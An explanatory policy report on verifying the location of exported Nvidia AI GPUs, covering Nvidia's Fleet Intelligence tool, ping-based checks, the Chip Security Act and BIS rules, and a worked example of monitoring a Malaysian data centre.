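In November the tool became part of Nvidia's export compliance. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, a Tom's Hardware article citing Bloomberg, reported that Nvidia newly required cloud companies in the region to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it was extending the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after shipment and to apply the Commerce Department's remote-access rule worldwide.

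Bloomberg's reporters saw the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). Nvidia still worded its reason cautiously, citing "possible smuggling and diversion" without conceding that any diversion took place. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Huang was due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, three days after the announcement.

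### What the agent collects

Customers install a small background program, called an agent, on each server. An administrator creates a token in the customer's Nvidia account and gives it to the agent, which uses it to register the server. The server appears in the customer's online inventory within about five minutes, according to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide.

From then on, the agent sends Nvidia's cloud service a stream of readings, or telemetry. Nvidia (2026) lists power use, temperature, clock speeds, memory, network activity and error codes. The agent is read-only, so it can't change a GPU's settings or shut the GPU down. Outsiders can check this claim because Nvidia has published the agent's source code, but they can't inspect the software on Nvidia's servers in the same way.

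Publishing the code also has a drawback for export control, because the customer has full control of the server's operating system and could run an altered agent that sends invented temperatures or replays old readings. Attestation is harder to fake because the GPU must sign measurements of its firmware and configuration together with a fresh random number. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values that the company produces for each firmware version, and returns a pass or a fail.

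Fleet Intelligence repeats this check daily or when the customer asks for it. The check works only on recent chips, according to Nvidia's launch post and *DEB Installation* guide. The tool covered three generations of GPU at launch, and Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that version 1.4 added two older ones.

| GPU generation | Examples | Telemetry | Attestation through the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
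| Vera Rubin | Successor to Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes | Yes |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Since version 1.4 | No |
| Ampere | A100 | Since version 1.4 | No |

Fleet Intelligence does not currently attest Hopper chips, so an exporter of H100s gets telemetry without the signature that would tie it to a particular chip. H100s can sign attestations, as the 2025 location demonstration showed, but that demonstration used the chip's confidential computing features. Fleet Intelligence attests servers with confidential computing turned off, which may be why it excludes Hopper. According to TechRound, an Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025 that the company was looking at options for older generations.

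### Where the location comes from

According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, the tool's inventory report can give each server's city, country, latitude and longitude, along with its public internet address and its GPUs' serial numbers. It can also give a "compute zone", such as the name of a data centre, but the customer passes this label to the agent and could label a server in Shenzhen "Singapore".

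Nvidia does not explain in its launch post or guides how the service works out the city and coordinates. According to TechInformed's summary of a Reuters report, the software verifies location using the time it takes to communicate with servers that Nvidia operates. A simpler method would be to look up the monitored server's public internet address in a database that matches addresses to places.

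The choice of method matters because an address is easy to disguise. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the agent can send its data through a proxy, an intermediate computer that many companies use for security. An address lookup would then probably give the proxy's location. A smuggler could put a proxy in Singapore and leave the GPUs in Shenzhen, and an honest company that uses one proxy for several countries could be mistaken for a smuggler. A timed reply that only the GPU could sign would reveal the detour through the proxy.

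Timing would help only if Nvidia had servers close enough to its customers. If it timed replies only from California, any reply slow enough to have come from Singapore, about 13,600 km away, could also have come from Shenzhen, about 11,100 km away. Nvidia would need a landmark server in or near Singapore, and it has not published a list of the places it measures from.

The reliability of the location check also depends on which message Nvidia times, because telemetry doesn't need the GPU's key. According to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, the prototype used round trips to Nvidia's attestation servers. If those round trips include the time the GPU takes to measure its firmware and sign the result, the check may be too slow to place a server in one country.

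### What an auditor receives

Since version 1.5, customers have been able to download an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. Nvidia's *Reports* guide recommends these reports for audits and regulatory compliance. An auditor can use Nvidia's public key to confirm that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has changed it since, so a customer can't replace "China" with "Singapore" without detection. But if the service had the wrong location when it produced the report, the signed file will contain that error.

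A signed report can also be incomplete. Customers can limit a report to certain compute zones, groups of servers or tags, and Nvidia's interface lets them request a signature on the filtered version. If a company had 1,000 servers and reported 900, the signature would still be valid. To find the missing 100, an auditor would have to compare the serial numbers in the report with the exporter's sales records.

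In version 1.3, Nvidia fixed a fault that gave duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, which belong to the Blackwell generation. An auditor who compared an older report with the sales records might have concluded that some of those GPUs were missing when they were only mislabelled.

The customer remains the auditor's main source. If a report's signature fails, Nvidia advises asking the customer for a new copy before concluding that the report is forged, because Nvidia may have replaced its signing key. Stanciuc says the tool's records feed BIS audits, but Nvidia has not said whether it will give the bureau any data outside an audit.

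### Missing servers and failed checks

A customer can stop a server from reporting with a single command, and may have an ordinary reason to do so, such as retiring the machine. The inventory keeps the time of the agent's last contact, and reports continue to list removed machines with their removal dates. These records would give an investigator a place to start, as long as they still exist. The tool keeps data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change that period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

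The tool can alert the customer to problems by email, the messaging service Slack or an automated message to another program. These alerts suit a company looking for faulty GPUs, but they are little use if the customer is the smuggler, unless someone at Nvidia also watches for servers that move or stop reporting. Nvidia has not said whether anyone will do that, or what would happen if a server failed a check.

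A check can also fail when the customer has done nothing wrong. Intel, which runs its own attestation service, warns that delays at Nvidia's service can let the random number expire before the check is complete. If Nvidia cut off a neocloud's supply after one failure, it could punish the customer for a fault in Nvidia's own system.

Servers that never enrol are a larger problem, because Fleet Intelligence can't find them. The Chinese recipients in the Supermicro case, for example, would have had no reason to install the agent. Nvidia could still learn which GPUs were missing by comparing the serial numbers of those it had sold with the serial numbers of those that reported.

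That comparison could be useful in a case like Megaspeed's. If the company had enrolled every GPU on arrival, there would be a serial number for each of the roughly 50,000 that are unaccounted for, with the date and place of its last report. If GPUs had vanished before enrolment, Nvidia would at least know which ones to ask about. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so those companies would have to tell Nvidia which buyer received which GPUs.

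Nvidia monitors about 100,000 GPUs with the tool, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no total for its installed GPUs, so nobody outside the company can work out what share the tool covers. Until November, most customers could choose whether to install it, and those with something to hide were presumably the least likely to do so.

The new requirement should reach less willing customers, but Nvidia has not said when it takes effect, which chips it covers or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. Nvidia has named only neoclouds outside the United States, so a university, a manufacturer or a reseller in Malaysia might not have to enrol, and a smuggler could pose as one of them.

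### What Nvidia leaves for other vendors

An independent company would have less reason than Nvidia to overlook diversion. Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, and it has more than $170 billion at stake in neoclouds, according to a report in The Information summarised in *Huang* (Dina, 2026). It would therefore be checking on companies it finances, and could lose both a customer and an investment if it found that one had diverted chips. This doesn't show that Nvidia would hide a case, but it gives BIS a reason to want someone else to examine the evidence.

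Neoclouds may have their own reason to prefer a tracking service independent of Nvidia. Fleet Intelligence gives Nvidia, their main supplier, a detailed record of how busy their GPUs are, which Nvidia could use when negotiating their next order. A separate service could collect only each GPU's identity and location.

Fleet Intelligence is also limited to Nvidia hardware. The agent checks that a server has a supported Nvidia GPU before enrolling it. A cloud company that also exports AMD chips to its foreign data centres would need a second system for them, whereas a control board like Axiado's could report on a server regardless of which GPUs it contained.

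Older chips are another opening for companies such as Lucid, which is already using attestation on H100s in its European test, with confidential computing features that Fleet Intelligence does not use. This market will shrink as operators replace their Hopper servers, and could disappear sooner if Nvidia extends Fleet Intelligence's attestation to Hopper chips.

The gap in tamper detection may last longer. Nvidia describes a GPU's configuration as "untampered" when the firmware and settings match its reference values. The tool can show that a GPU has disappeared from a server, because its inventory lists the number of GPUs present and their serial numbers. But it has no sensor to detect an opened case or a probe attached to the board. To detect these, an exporter would need a seal or an enclosure such as the one TamperSec is developing.

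Nvidia is also beginning to collect data from outside the server's main operating system. Its recent release notes mention an "out-of-band" collector and the names of baseboard management controllers. Nvidia seems to use the collector to monitor hardware health, but the same channel could carry identity or location checks. Nvidia would then compete more directly with Lucid's module and Axiado's boards.

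### Why the chipmaker has the advantage

An outside vendor can't be fully independent of Nvidia. Intel offers its attestation service as a separate check on cloud computers, but when a customer asks it to verify an Nvidia GPU, it forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and passes on Nvidia's answer. A company that compared the measurements itself would still need Nvidia to supply the correct values, as Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* explains. If Nvidia wrongly vouched for a GPU, neither arrangement would be likely to reveal it.

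Only Nvidia can improve the check inside the chip. It could add firmware that signs a landmark's challenge within a predictable fraction of a millisecond, so that signing time no longer made the location estimate less precise. It could also revoke the certificate of a GPU that went missing. Attestation results already include the certificate's status, so the GPU would fail its next check. It could still run AI models, which is consistent with Nvidia's promise not to build kill switches.

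Nvidia can also reach customers that a startup would struggle to persuade. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence helped its customers get approved for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it". A company that has installed Fleet Intelligence has little reason to pay for a second tracker unless a regulator asks for one.

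A startup might do better by building on Nvidia's tool than by replacing it. Nvidia's licence lets other companies reuse the agent's code, and the agent can send its telemetry to servers that Nvidia doesn't run. With a customer's permission, GeoComply or Lucid could receive the readings directly, time the GPUs' replies to its own landmarks and give BIS a second estimate of where the GPUs are. Nvidia would still have to vouch for each GPU's key and supply the fast signed reply.

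## US law and the demand for tracking products

Most of the demand for products other than Nvidia's free tool has to come from the US government, because current law gives exporters little reason to buy them. As IAPS explains, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with a chip unless they know that the reseller intends to divert it. BIS treats suspicious facts about a sale as red flags that the exporter must ask about, and exporters may not deliberately avoid learning of them.

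Installing a tracker can put an exporter at a disadvantage. If the tracker shows that 40 servers have stopped responding, that is a red flag, and the exporter must investigate or risk a penalty. A competitor that sold the same servers without a tracker gets no such warning. The Chip Security Act is the main proposal for a law that would remove this disadvantage by requiring every exporter to check on its hardware.

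### The bill as introduced

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House in May 2025. The bill covered the export-control categories for advanced AI chips and for computers that contain them. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days from enactment to require location verification on each of these products before it was exported, re-exported to another country or transferred within a foreign country.

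Under the bill, a transfer is a change of user or use. The bill would therefore cover a server already in Malaysia if its owner resold it there, but not if the same user kept it for the same purpose. This would create little demand for retrofitting servers already abroad, though the ability to retrofit them is one of the main attractions of Lucid's module.

Export licence holders would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a product was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or showed signs of tampering.

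Commerce then had a year to study further mechanisms, including protection against tampering, ways to verify what a chip is computing, and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip functions. If Commerce judged any of them appropriate, it had to require them within two years of finishing the study. The last mechanism listed could have led to a kill switch, which the May text did not prohibit.

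### What changed by 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible version with longer deadlines in March 2026. Several of the changes first appeared in August 2025 in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which proposed adding the measure to that year's defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version and criticises the longer deadlines. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) revised the text again in June for the next defence bill.

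| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year, with a report to Congress at 210 days and draft rules at 270 |
| What the mechanism must establish | The product's location | Whether the product has gone illegally to a country of concern | The same, as far as Commerce's report supports it |
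| When a company must report to BIS | When it has credible information of diversion or tampering | When a mechanism can't rule out diversion, after reasonable time for checks or repairs | The same, but Commerce may omit this duty |
| Study of further mechanisms due | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

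The new test is easier to pass using ping times. A fast reply to a landmark server in Singapore can rule out a location in China, even if it can't distinguish Singapore from Malaysia. The countries of concern are those under a US arms embargo, plus any that the Commerce Department adds.

The reporting rule became stricter in March. The May 2025 text required no report from a company that had heard nothing about its servers. The committee's version requires the company to report a server that stops responding, once it has had time to look for a fault. Someone would have to run the checks and follow up on each failure, and a tracking company could sell that service. In June, a change let Commerce decide whether to impose this duty.

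The June amendment also narrows coverage to products designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves out ordinary processors and network-switch chips and does not apply to hardware inside the United States.

### Kill switches and hardware changes

The August 2025 draft introduced a clause on kill switches and geofencing, and the June amendment keeps it. Under the clause, nothing in the measure directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions. This is weaker than a ban because the amendment leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. To require a kill switch, Commerce would need authority from elsewhere in export-control law.

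More important for vendors, the amendment does not direct Commerce to require any location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. An exporter could still choose a control board from Axiado or Lucid, since the definition of a security mechanism includes hardware, but Commerce would not have to require one. A firmware or software update fits the wording better, and Nvidia is in the best position to supply it.

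The later study is more promising for makers of tamper-resistant hardware such as TamperSec. The June version still requires Commerce to examine ways to prevent tampering and estimate the cost of defeating them at scale. It no longer lists verifying what a chip computes, which is closer to Lucid's business, though Commerce may add other methods.

### Whether an inspection would be enough

In-person inspection probably would not have satisfied the May 2025 bill, because the product itself had to carry the mechanism. It could satisfy the 2026 versions. The June amendment lists four kinds of mechanism:

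- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all its chips
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a country of concern

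Commerce would choose among them and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An exporter could not simply pick the cheapest.

Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The Supermicro case supports this objection. In addition to the dummy servers, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection, according to IAPS. IAPS recommends checking the credentials of everyone who meets the inspectors and testing that the equipment works.

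Inspectors also tend to check only a sample. Suppose 100 of a customer's 1,000 servers have gone to China. An inspector who checks 20 at random has about an 88 percent chance of picking at least one of the missing servers. If only 10 have gone, the chance falls to about 18 percent. A tracking product can query all 1,000 servers every day.

Other methods need no tracking product. IAPS suggests that an exporter could ask a customer to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. A customer who had diverted them would struggle to comply. IAPS rates this method as highly effective, but exporters do not yet use it for verification.

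The second option on the list could remove some of the largest potential buyers from the market, because American cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon could vouch for chips in their own foreign data centres if they kept continuous control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The main buyers would then be foreign neoclouds and the companies that export to them. Nvidia already requires those neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, so an outside vendor's best chance is for Commerce to ask for evidence from somebody other than the chipmaker.

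### The defence bill and the January deadline

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a vote of 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The Bloomberg Government article also said that the Supermicro indictment a week earlier had given the bill new urgency.

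Supporters then moved to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the act among three chip-export measures in that text. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment.

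As of 9 December, the measure was not law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The Senate must also pass the bill and the president must sign it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

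The chip measures' prospects improved on 3 December, when Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Jensen Huang testified before the committee the same day. Techkoll, summarising press coverage, reports that Huang acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had reached China despite the restrictions. Shepardson and Freifeld also link the measures' momentum to revelations of an affair between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

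If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026 and negotiators kept the June deadlines, Commerce would have to report to Congress by 29 July 2027 and issue draft rules by 27 September. The first requirement would be due by the end of 2027. Any further mechanisms, such as tamper-resistant enclosures, might not become compulsory until the end of 2030. Commerce could move faster, as Rehman urges, but a startup that depends on the mandate should plan for at least a year without income from it.

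### The November rule and rented chips

The BIS rule on remote access took effect much sooner. The bureau announced it on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which let it skip the usual advance notice and public comment, and it came into force three days later. It includes the licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get the new licences.

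The other part covers rentals. It requires a licence to supply data centres that will provide significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent in any of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres and exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect owners.

A location check can't detect a prohibited rental. Suppose a neocloud in Johor, Malaysia, has 1,000 GPUs and rents 600 of them to a Singaporean company whose parent is in Shenzhen. Even if every GPU responds to the Singapore landmark within 2 ms, every seal is intact and every attestation is valid, the exporter may lack a licence it needed.

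Catching this requires finding out who owns the Singaporean company. IAPS recommends that exporters use specialised services to search corporate filings for links to prohibited buyers. It notes that such a search works before a sale but can't serve as continuous monitoring, and a neocloud can sign up a new tenant the day after the chips arrive. IAPS therefore also suggests auditing how much computing capacity each cloud company provides to its customers, which nobody yet does for export control.

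Tracking products could supply some of the evidence for such an audit. The rule applies only to significant amounts of computing power, so a cloud company may want to prove that a tenant used only a little. Lucid's power readings and job receipts could help prove this, and Fleet Intelligence records how busy each GPU is. The auditor would still have to match each job to a tenant and each tenant to an owner. In the short run, the rental part of the rule helps firms that research company ownership more than firms that track chips.

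The licence requirement for the five countries could create more demand for tracking products, because BIS can attach conditions to a licence. If BIS made regular location checks a condition of shipping to Malaysia, demand would begin with the next approved sale, even if Congress passed no new law.

### Export approvals and federal programmes

BIS approves some foreign data centres in advance as Validated End Users, which lets exporters ship to them without a licence for each sale. In return, the data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to IAPS. A report signed partly by the GPUs would be better evidence than a list compiled by the operator, so this programme would be a natural place to introduce tracking.

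America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that Commerce and other agencies work with industry to explore location verification on AI chips. It doesn't bind exporters. Huizenga has presented the Chip Security Act as support for the plan.

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order the same month, helps groups of US companies sell foreign buyers a complete package of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The order requires each package to include security measures for the AI systems and to comply with export controls, but it does not require anyone to verify where the chips are. A group might offer tracking anyway to make approval easier, especially for sales to a country that BIS considers risky.

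### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bill Foster, the bill's co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

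Foster has an interest in the bill, so this recollection is weak evidence by itself. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that Nvidia can deploy monitoring software on a large scale. But the association is right that the technology is largely untested against owners who cheat, which is the most important test for smuggling. The bill partly addresses this objection by requiring only feasible techniques and allowing inspections.

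Chinese regulators raised another objection, about backdoors, with Nvidia in 2025. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Chinese government criticised the plan to put the three chip measures in the defence bill. Complaints from Beijing alone are a poor reason to drop a measure meant to keep smuggled chips out of China, but a bank in Singapore or a ministry in Brazil might worry about backdoors too.

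The June amendment offers these buyers some reassurance because it does not direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. Buyers can also check what Nvidia's agent collects by reading its published code. Even so, a buyer who accepts firmware updates from an American company must trust future updates as well as the current one.

If enough buyers distrust the checks, US companies could lose sales to foreign chipmakers. The June amendment would let Commerce waive the requirements, but the conditions are narrow, and a company losing customers could wait a long time for relief. The department would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burdened US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export-control powers had not dealt adequately with competing foreign chips. It would also have to send Congress a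 quantitative analysis at least 30 days before granting the waiver.

Privacy objections depend on what a product collects. A timed ping reveals little beyond a chip's identity and rough location, whereas Fleet Intelligence also collects detailed data on how customers use their GPUs. The amendment would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and demand this information from anyone involved in making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help to verify an AI treaty. The record would give the US government a list of a foreign cloud company's sites and equipment. The amendment would require Commerce to allow flexibility where a country's privacy or data-localisation laws conflict with the checks, but it leaves the details to the department.

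Supporters of the bill also make a commercial argument, that officials might allow more exports if they could verify where chips were. According to the May 2025 text, this would lead to larger shipments and faster approval for more countries. Honest buyers might welcome the change. Under the November rule, a data centre in Singapore now needs a licence partly because other companies in the region have diverted chips, and it has no standard way to prove that its own chips are still there.

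So far, this benefit is only a possibility. The August 2025 draft would have required Commerce to develop faster licensing for products with improved mechanisms. The June amendment calls for unspecified incentives and for recommendations on easing export limits, but it doesn't commit Commerce to easing any. Even reliable location checks wouldn't show who rents the hardware, so BIS could reasonably still require a licence for a neocloud whose customers it doesn't know.

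### Who pays for the products now

No tracking mandate is in force, so the vendors rely on money from other sources. GeoComply relies on its betting and broadcasting clients, while Lucid and Axiado have other sales and money from investors. Nvidia can offer its tracker for free because it makes its money from selling chips.

Tamper-resistant enclosures depend more on philanthropy. A 2024 grant round supported TamperSec, and Longview Philanthropy later made a funding offer. These donors mainly want to reduce the risks from advanced AI, including through future treaties, and can fund a prototype that has no customers yet. But their money is for research and early development, and equipping thousands of exported servers would require paying customers.

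The US government might become a buyer. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, though IAPS doubts that even this would give the bureau enough resources for its work. IAPS would like BIS to accredit private auditors to do some of the checks, with either exporters or the government paying. No such system exists yet. If BIS created one, auditors could buy location evidence from several vendors and would have a reason to want some from companies other than Nvidia.

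If exporters paid an outside vendor 0.1 percent of a server's price, the fee would be $280 for one of the eight-GPU servers in the Californian smuggling case. At that rate, Lucid would have to cover about 46,000 servers to bring in as much as its $13 million funding round. Those servers would hold about 370,000 GPUs, more than three times as many as Nvidia says it now monitors for free.

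## Fitting tracking into an exported data centre

If BIS made location checks a condition of an export licence, the chipmaker, the server maker, the buyer and the operator of the landmark servers would all have work to do. An invented example shows how they might divide the work and where it could fail. An American server maker sells 1,250 servers, each with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, to a Malaysian cloud company with a data centre in Johor. At the prices in the Californian smuggling case, the 10,000 GPUs would cost about $350 million.

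### At the factory

Each B200 arrives at the server maker with its own key and a certificate from Nvidia. The server maker has to switch on every server for final testing, so it can use the same session to send each GPU a random number, check the signed reply and record the GPU's identity. It then lists which of the 1,250 servers holds each of the 10,000 GPUs, and adds the buyer's name and the address in Johor. IAPS's 2024 report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggested including similar information in a chip registry, a central list of chips and their owners. If the exporter has chosen a control module or a seal, technicians fit it at this stage and add its number to the list.

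If the server maker links one GPU in a thousand to the wrong server, ten GPUs in a 10,000-GPU data centre will later look as if they have been diverted. Dishonest staff are a bigger worry, since prosecutors charged insiders in the Supermicro case. Nvidia should therefore send the registry its own list of the GPUs it sold to the server maker. Any GPU on that list that is missing from the server maker's records needs an explanation.

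### In transit

The servers travel switched off, so no landmark can time their replies. Until they arrive, the exporter has to rely on documents. An auditor can compare the quantities on the air waybill or bill of lading with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receipt. IAPS rates these checks as low in effectiveness because a moderately resourced smuggler can forge the papers. A private auditor also can't see the electronic export filings unless BIS shares them.

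The exporter can at least limit how long a diversion goes unnoticed by requiring every server to answer a landmark within, say, 30 days of delivery. It can also ship the servers in five batches of 250 and hold each batch until the servers in the previous one have answered. A buyer who diverted the first batch would get 2,000 GPUs, worth about $70 million, instead of all 10,000.

This precaution would delay the opening of an honest buyer's data centre. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells servers from a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the extra compliance under the November rule is already "time consuming" for customers who have passed screening.

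### At installation

The cloud company's engineers open the firewall to the landmarks and give each server several landmark addresses, so that the checks can continue if one landmark fails. A customer that keeps its servers off the internet for security can't do this and would need inspections instead.

Someone should test the network route before the servers arrive. The design document *Location Verification for AI Chips* warns that internet providers in some regions send domestic traffic through other countries. If the provider in Johor routed traffic to nearby Singapore through Hong Kong in both directions, each round trip would take at least 50 ms. Every GPU would fail the 13 ms limit for a Singapore landmark, even though none had moved. Finding a landmark with a direct connection to that provider, or changing the provider's routing, would fix this.

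Each of three landmarks then sends every GPU 20 pings to get a first reading, which comes to 600,000 pings for the site's 10,000 GPUs. Suppose the fastest signed replies to the Singapore landmark have a round trip of 2 ms. The GPUs are then within 300 km of it, which rules out China but not Singapore or Indonesia. The first reading also serves as a baseline for later ones.

An auditor has to visit to confirm which building the chips are in. IAPS suggests screening by serial number first, then confirming with attestation from a running chip. The auditor should bring fresh random numbers and have each chosen server disconnected from the outside network during the test, because otherwise the server could forward the request to a GPU elsewhere. Nvidia says it already checks customers' sites after shipment. CSET concluded that the most effective approach would probably combine ping-based location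 verification with a small number of physical inspections.

### How often to check

Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a 2025 proposal for looser limits on chips with security features, treats monthly checks as sufficient. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence attests GPUs daily. A server that answers every hour can't have moved from Johor to Shenzhen between two answers, because the flight takes more than three hours. Daily or monthly checks can't rule out that move, and a month is long enough to take a server almost anywhere.

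Checking 10,000 GPUs every hour takes fewer than three checks a second, which is little traffic, but nobody has published how much an hourly signature would disturb a GPU's other work. The control module could answer every hour and the GPUs once a day, but someone could then remove a GPU most of a day before its next check.

In IAPS's procedure, BIS periodically asks the exporter or the end user to start a check. It would be safer for the landmarks to start it, because a dishonest customer who controlled the timing could prepare for the check.

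### Silence and slow replies

A missed check does not prove smuggling. If 1 percent of the servers are off for maintenance on an average day, about 100 GPUs will not reply. But as Burga points out, a chip that stops replying also stops providing evidence that it is in the right place. The exporter therefore needs rules for how long to wait, and the pattern of missing replies can help set them. The time limits below are illustrative.

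| What the exporter sees | Likely innocent cause | First step | Ask an auditor to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU stops, but the other seven in its server answer | Failed GPU | Look for a repair record | After 3 days without a record |
| One server stops | Maintenance | Ask the cloud company | After 7 days |
| 200 servers stop within an hour | Power or network failure | Ask the internet provider and check nearby customers | After 24 hours |
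| All the replies slow down, with no gap | Traffic taking a new route | Trace the route | After a week without an explanation |
| 200 servers stop for two days, then answer slowly | A new network after a long outage | Ask where the servers are | At once |

The last two rows show why frequent checks are useful. If a cable breaks and the provider reroutes traffic through Hong Kong, replies may slow from 2 ms to more than 50 ms, much as they would if the servers had gone to China. If the replies never stopped for more than an hour, the servers have not moved that far, but a two-day gap before the slowdown allows enough time for a move.

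Waiting also protects the customer from faults on the tracking side. Someone might flood the landmarks with traffic to block the checks, but according to the design document, most such attacks last only hours. A single network fault can also delay all 10,000 replies, so the exporter should count those delays as one incident.

Small changes in response time are harder to interpret. If replies from 200 servers slow from 2 ms to 2.6 ms, the cloud company might have moved the servers to another building or changed a router. The 2024 IAPS report treats such a shift as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of an offence.

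### From a flag to a visit

When a flag remains unexplained, IAPS recommends using cheaper remote checks before sending an inspector. In a video walkthrough, an employee in Johor carries a camera through the building while the auditor gives instructions, which might be to hold up a code, go to a particular rack and open a server. Unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video. Fixed cameras would give continuous coverage. The tamper-proof cameras that nuclear inspectors use are not on sale. IAPS found an off-the-shelf model that appears suitable, but could not confirm that it stamps its footage with the place and time.

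Another option is to request particular GPUs by serial number. Under IAPS's proposal, the cloud company would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where trained staff would examine and return them. BIS could lend replacement GPUs in the meantime. A smuggler might be able to fly a GPU back from Shenzhen within 48 hours, so meeting the deadline alone is weak evidence that the GPU was in the data centre. IAPS would also require an established courier, whose records should show where the package was shipped from.

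IAPS expects these requests to add little to a data centre's normal replacement work. It cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs in which technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the Johor site would replace about 45 of its 10,000 GPUs each year. But if 5 percent of the GPUs were missing, the exporter would have to request about 60 at random to have a 95 percent chance of including a missing one. That would more than double the number of GPUs technicians remove in a year. With only five requests, the chance would fall to about 23 percent. Return requests are therefore better for following up a suspicion than for routinely checking one site.

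They also conflict with tamper protection. A technician can't remove a GPU from a sealed server without breaking the seal, so the exporter would have to request the whole server or pay for a new seal.

### Repairs

The replacement rate gives the exporter an idea of how many failures to expect, though it is based on only about five replacements a year, in chips older than the B200. If the cloud company reported 150 dead GPUs in a year instead of the expected 45, the exporter should ask why. If it reported 50, nobody could tell whether it had sold five healthy GPUs and reported them as dead.

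The exporter can close this gap by requiring the company to send back every failed GPU. Before swapping a GPU, the technician records the old and new serial numbers and the server. The old GPU stays on the company's account until the server maker receives it. A dead GPU may be unable to sign a challenge, so the server maker's staff have to examine the hardware to confirm that it is the right one. The replacement GPU signs a challenge and gives a first reading, as the originals did.

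A technician can replace a DC-SCM control module without replacing the motherboard, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes. This makes repairs easier but also lets someone move the module to a different server. The registry therefore has to link the module to the motherboard and the eight GPUs, and an unexplained change in any of these links should raise a flag.

### Resale and retirement

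Suppose that after five years the cloud company sells 200 servers to another Malaysian company and scraps the other 1,050. The sale may need a US licence because the November rule covers transfers within Malaysia, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The seller should report the sale before the servers leave, and remain responsible for them until the servers respond to a landmark from the new address.

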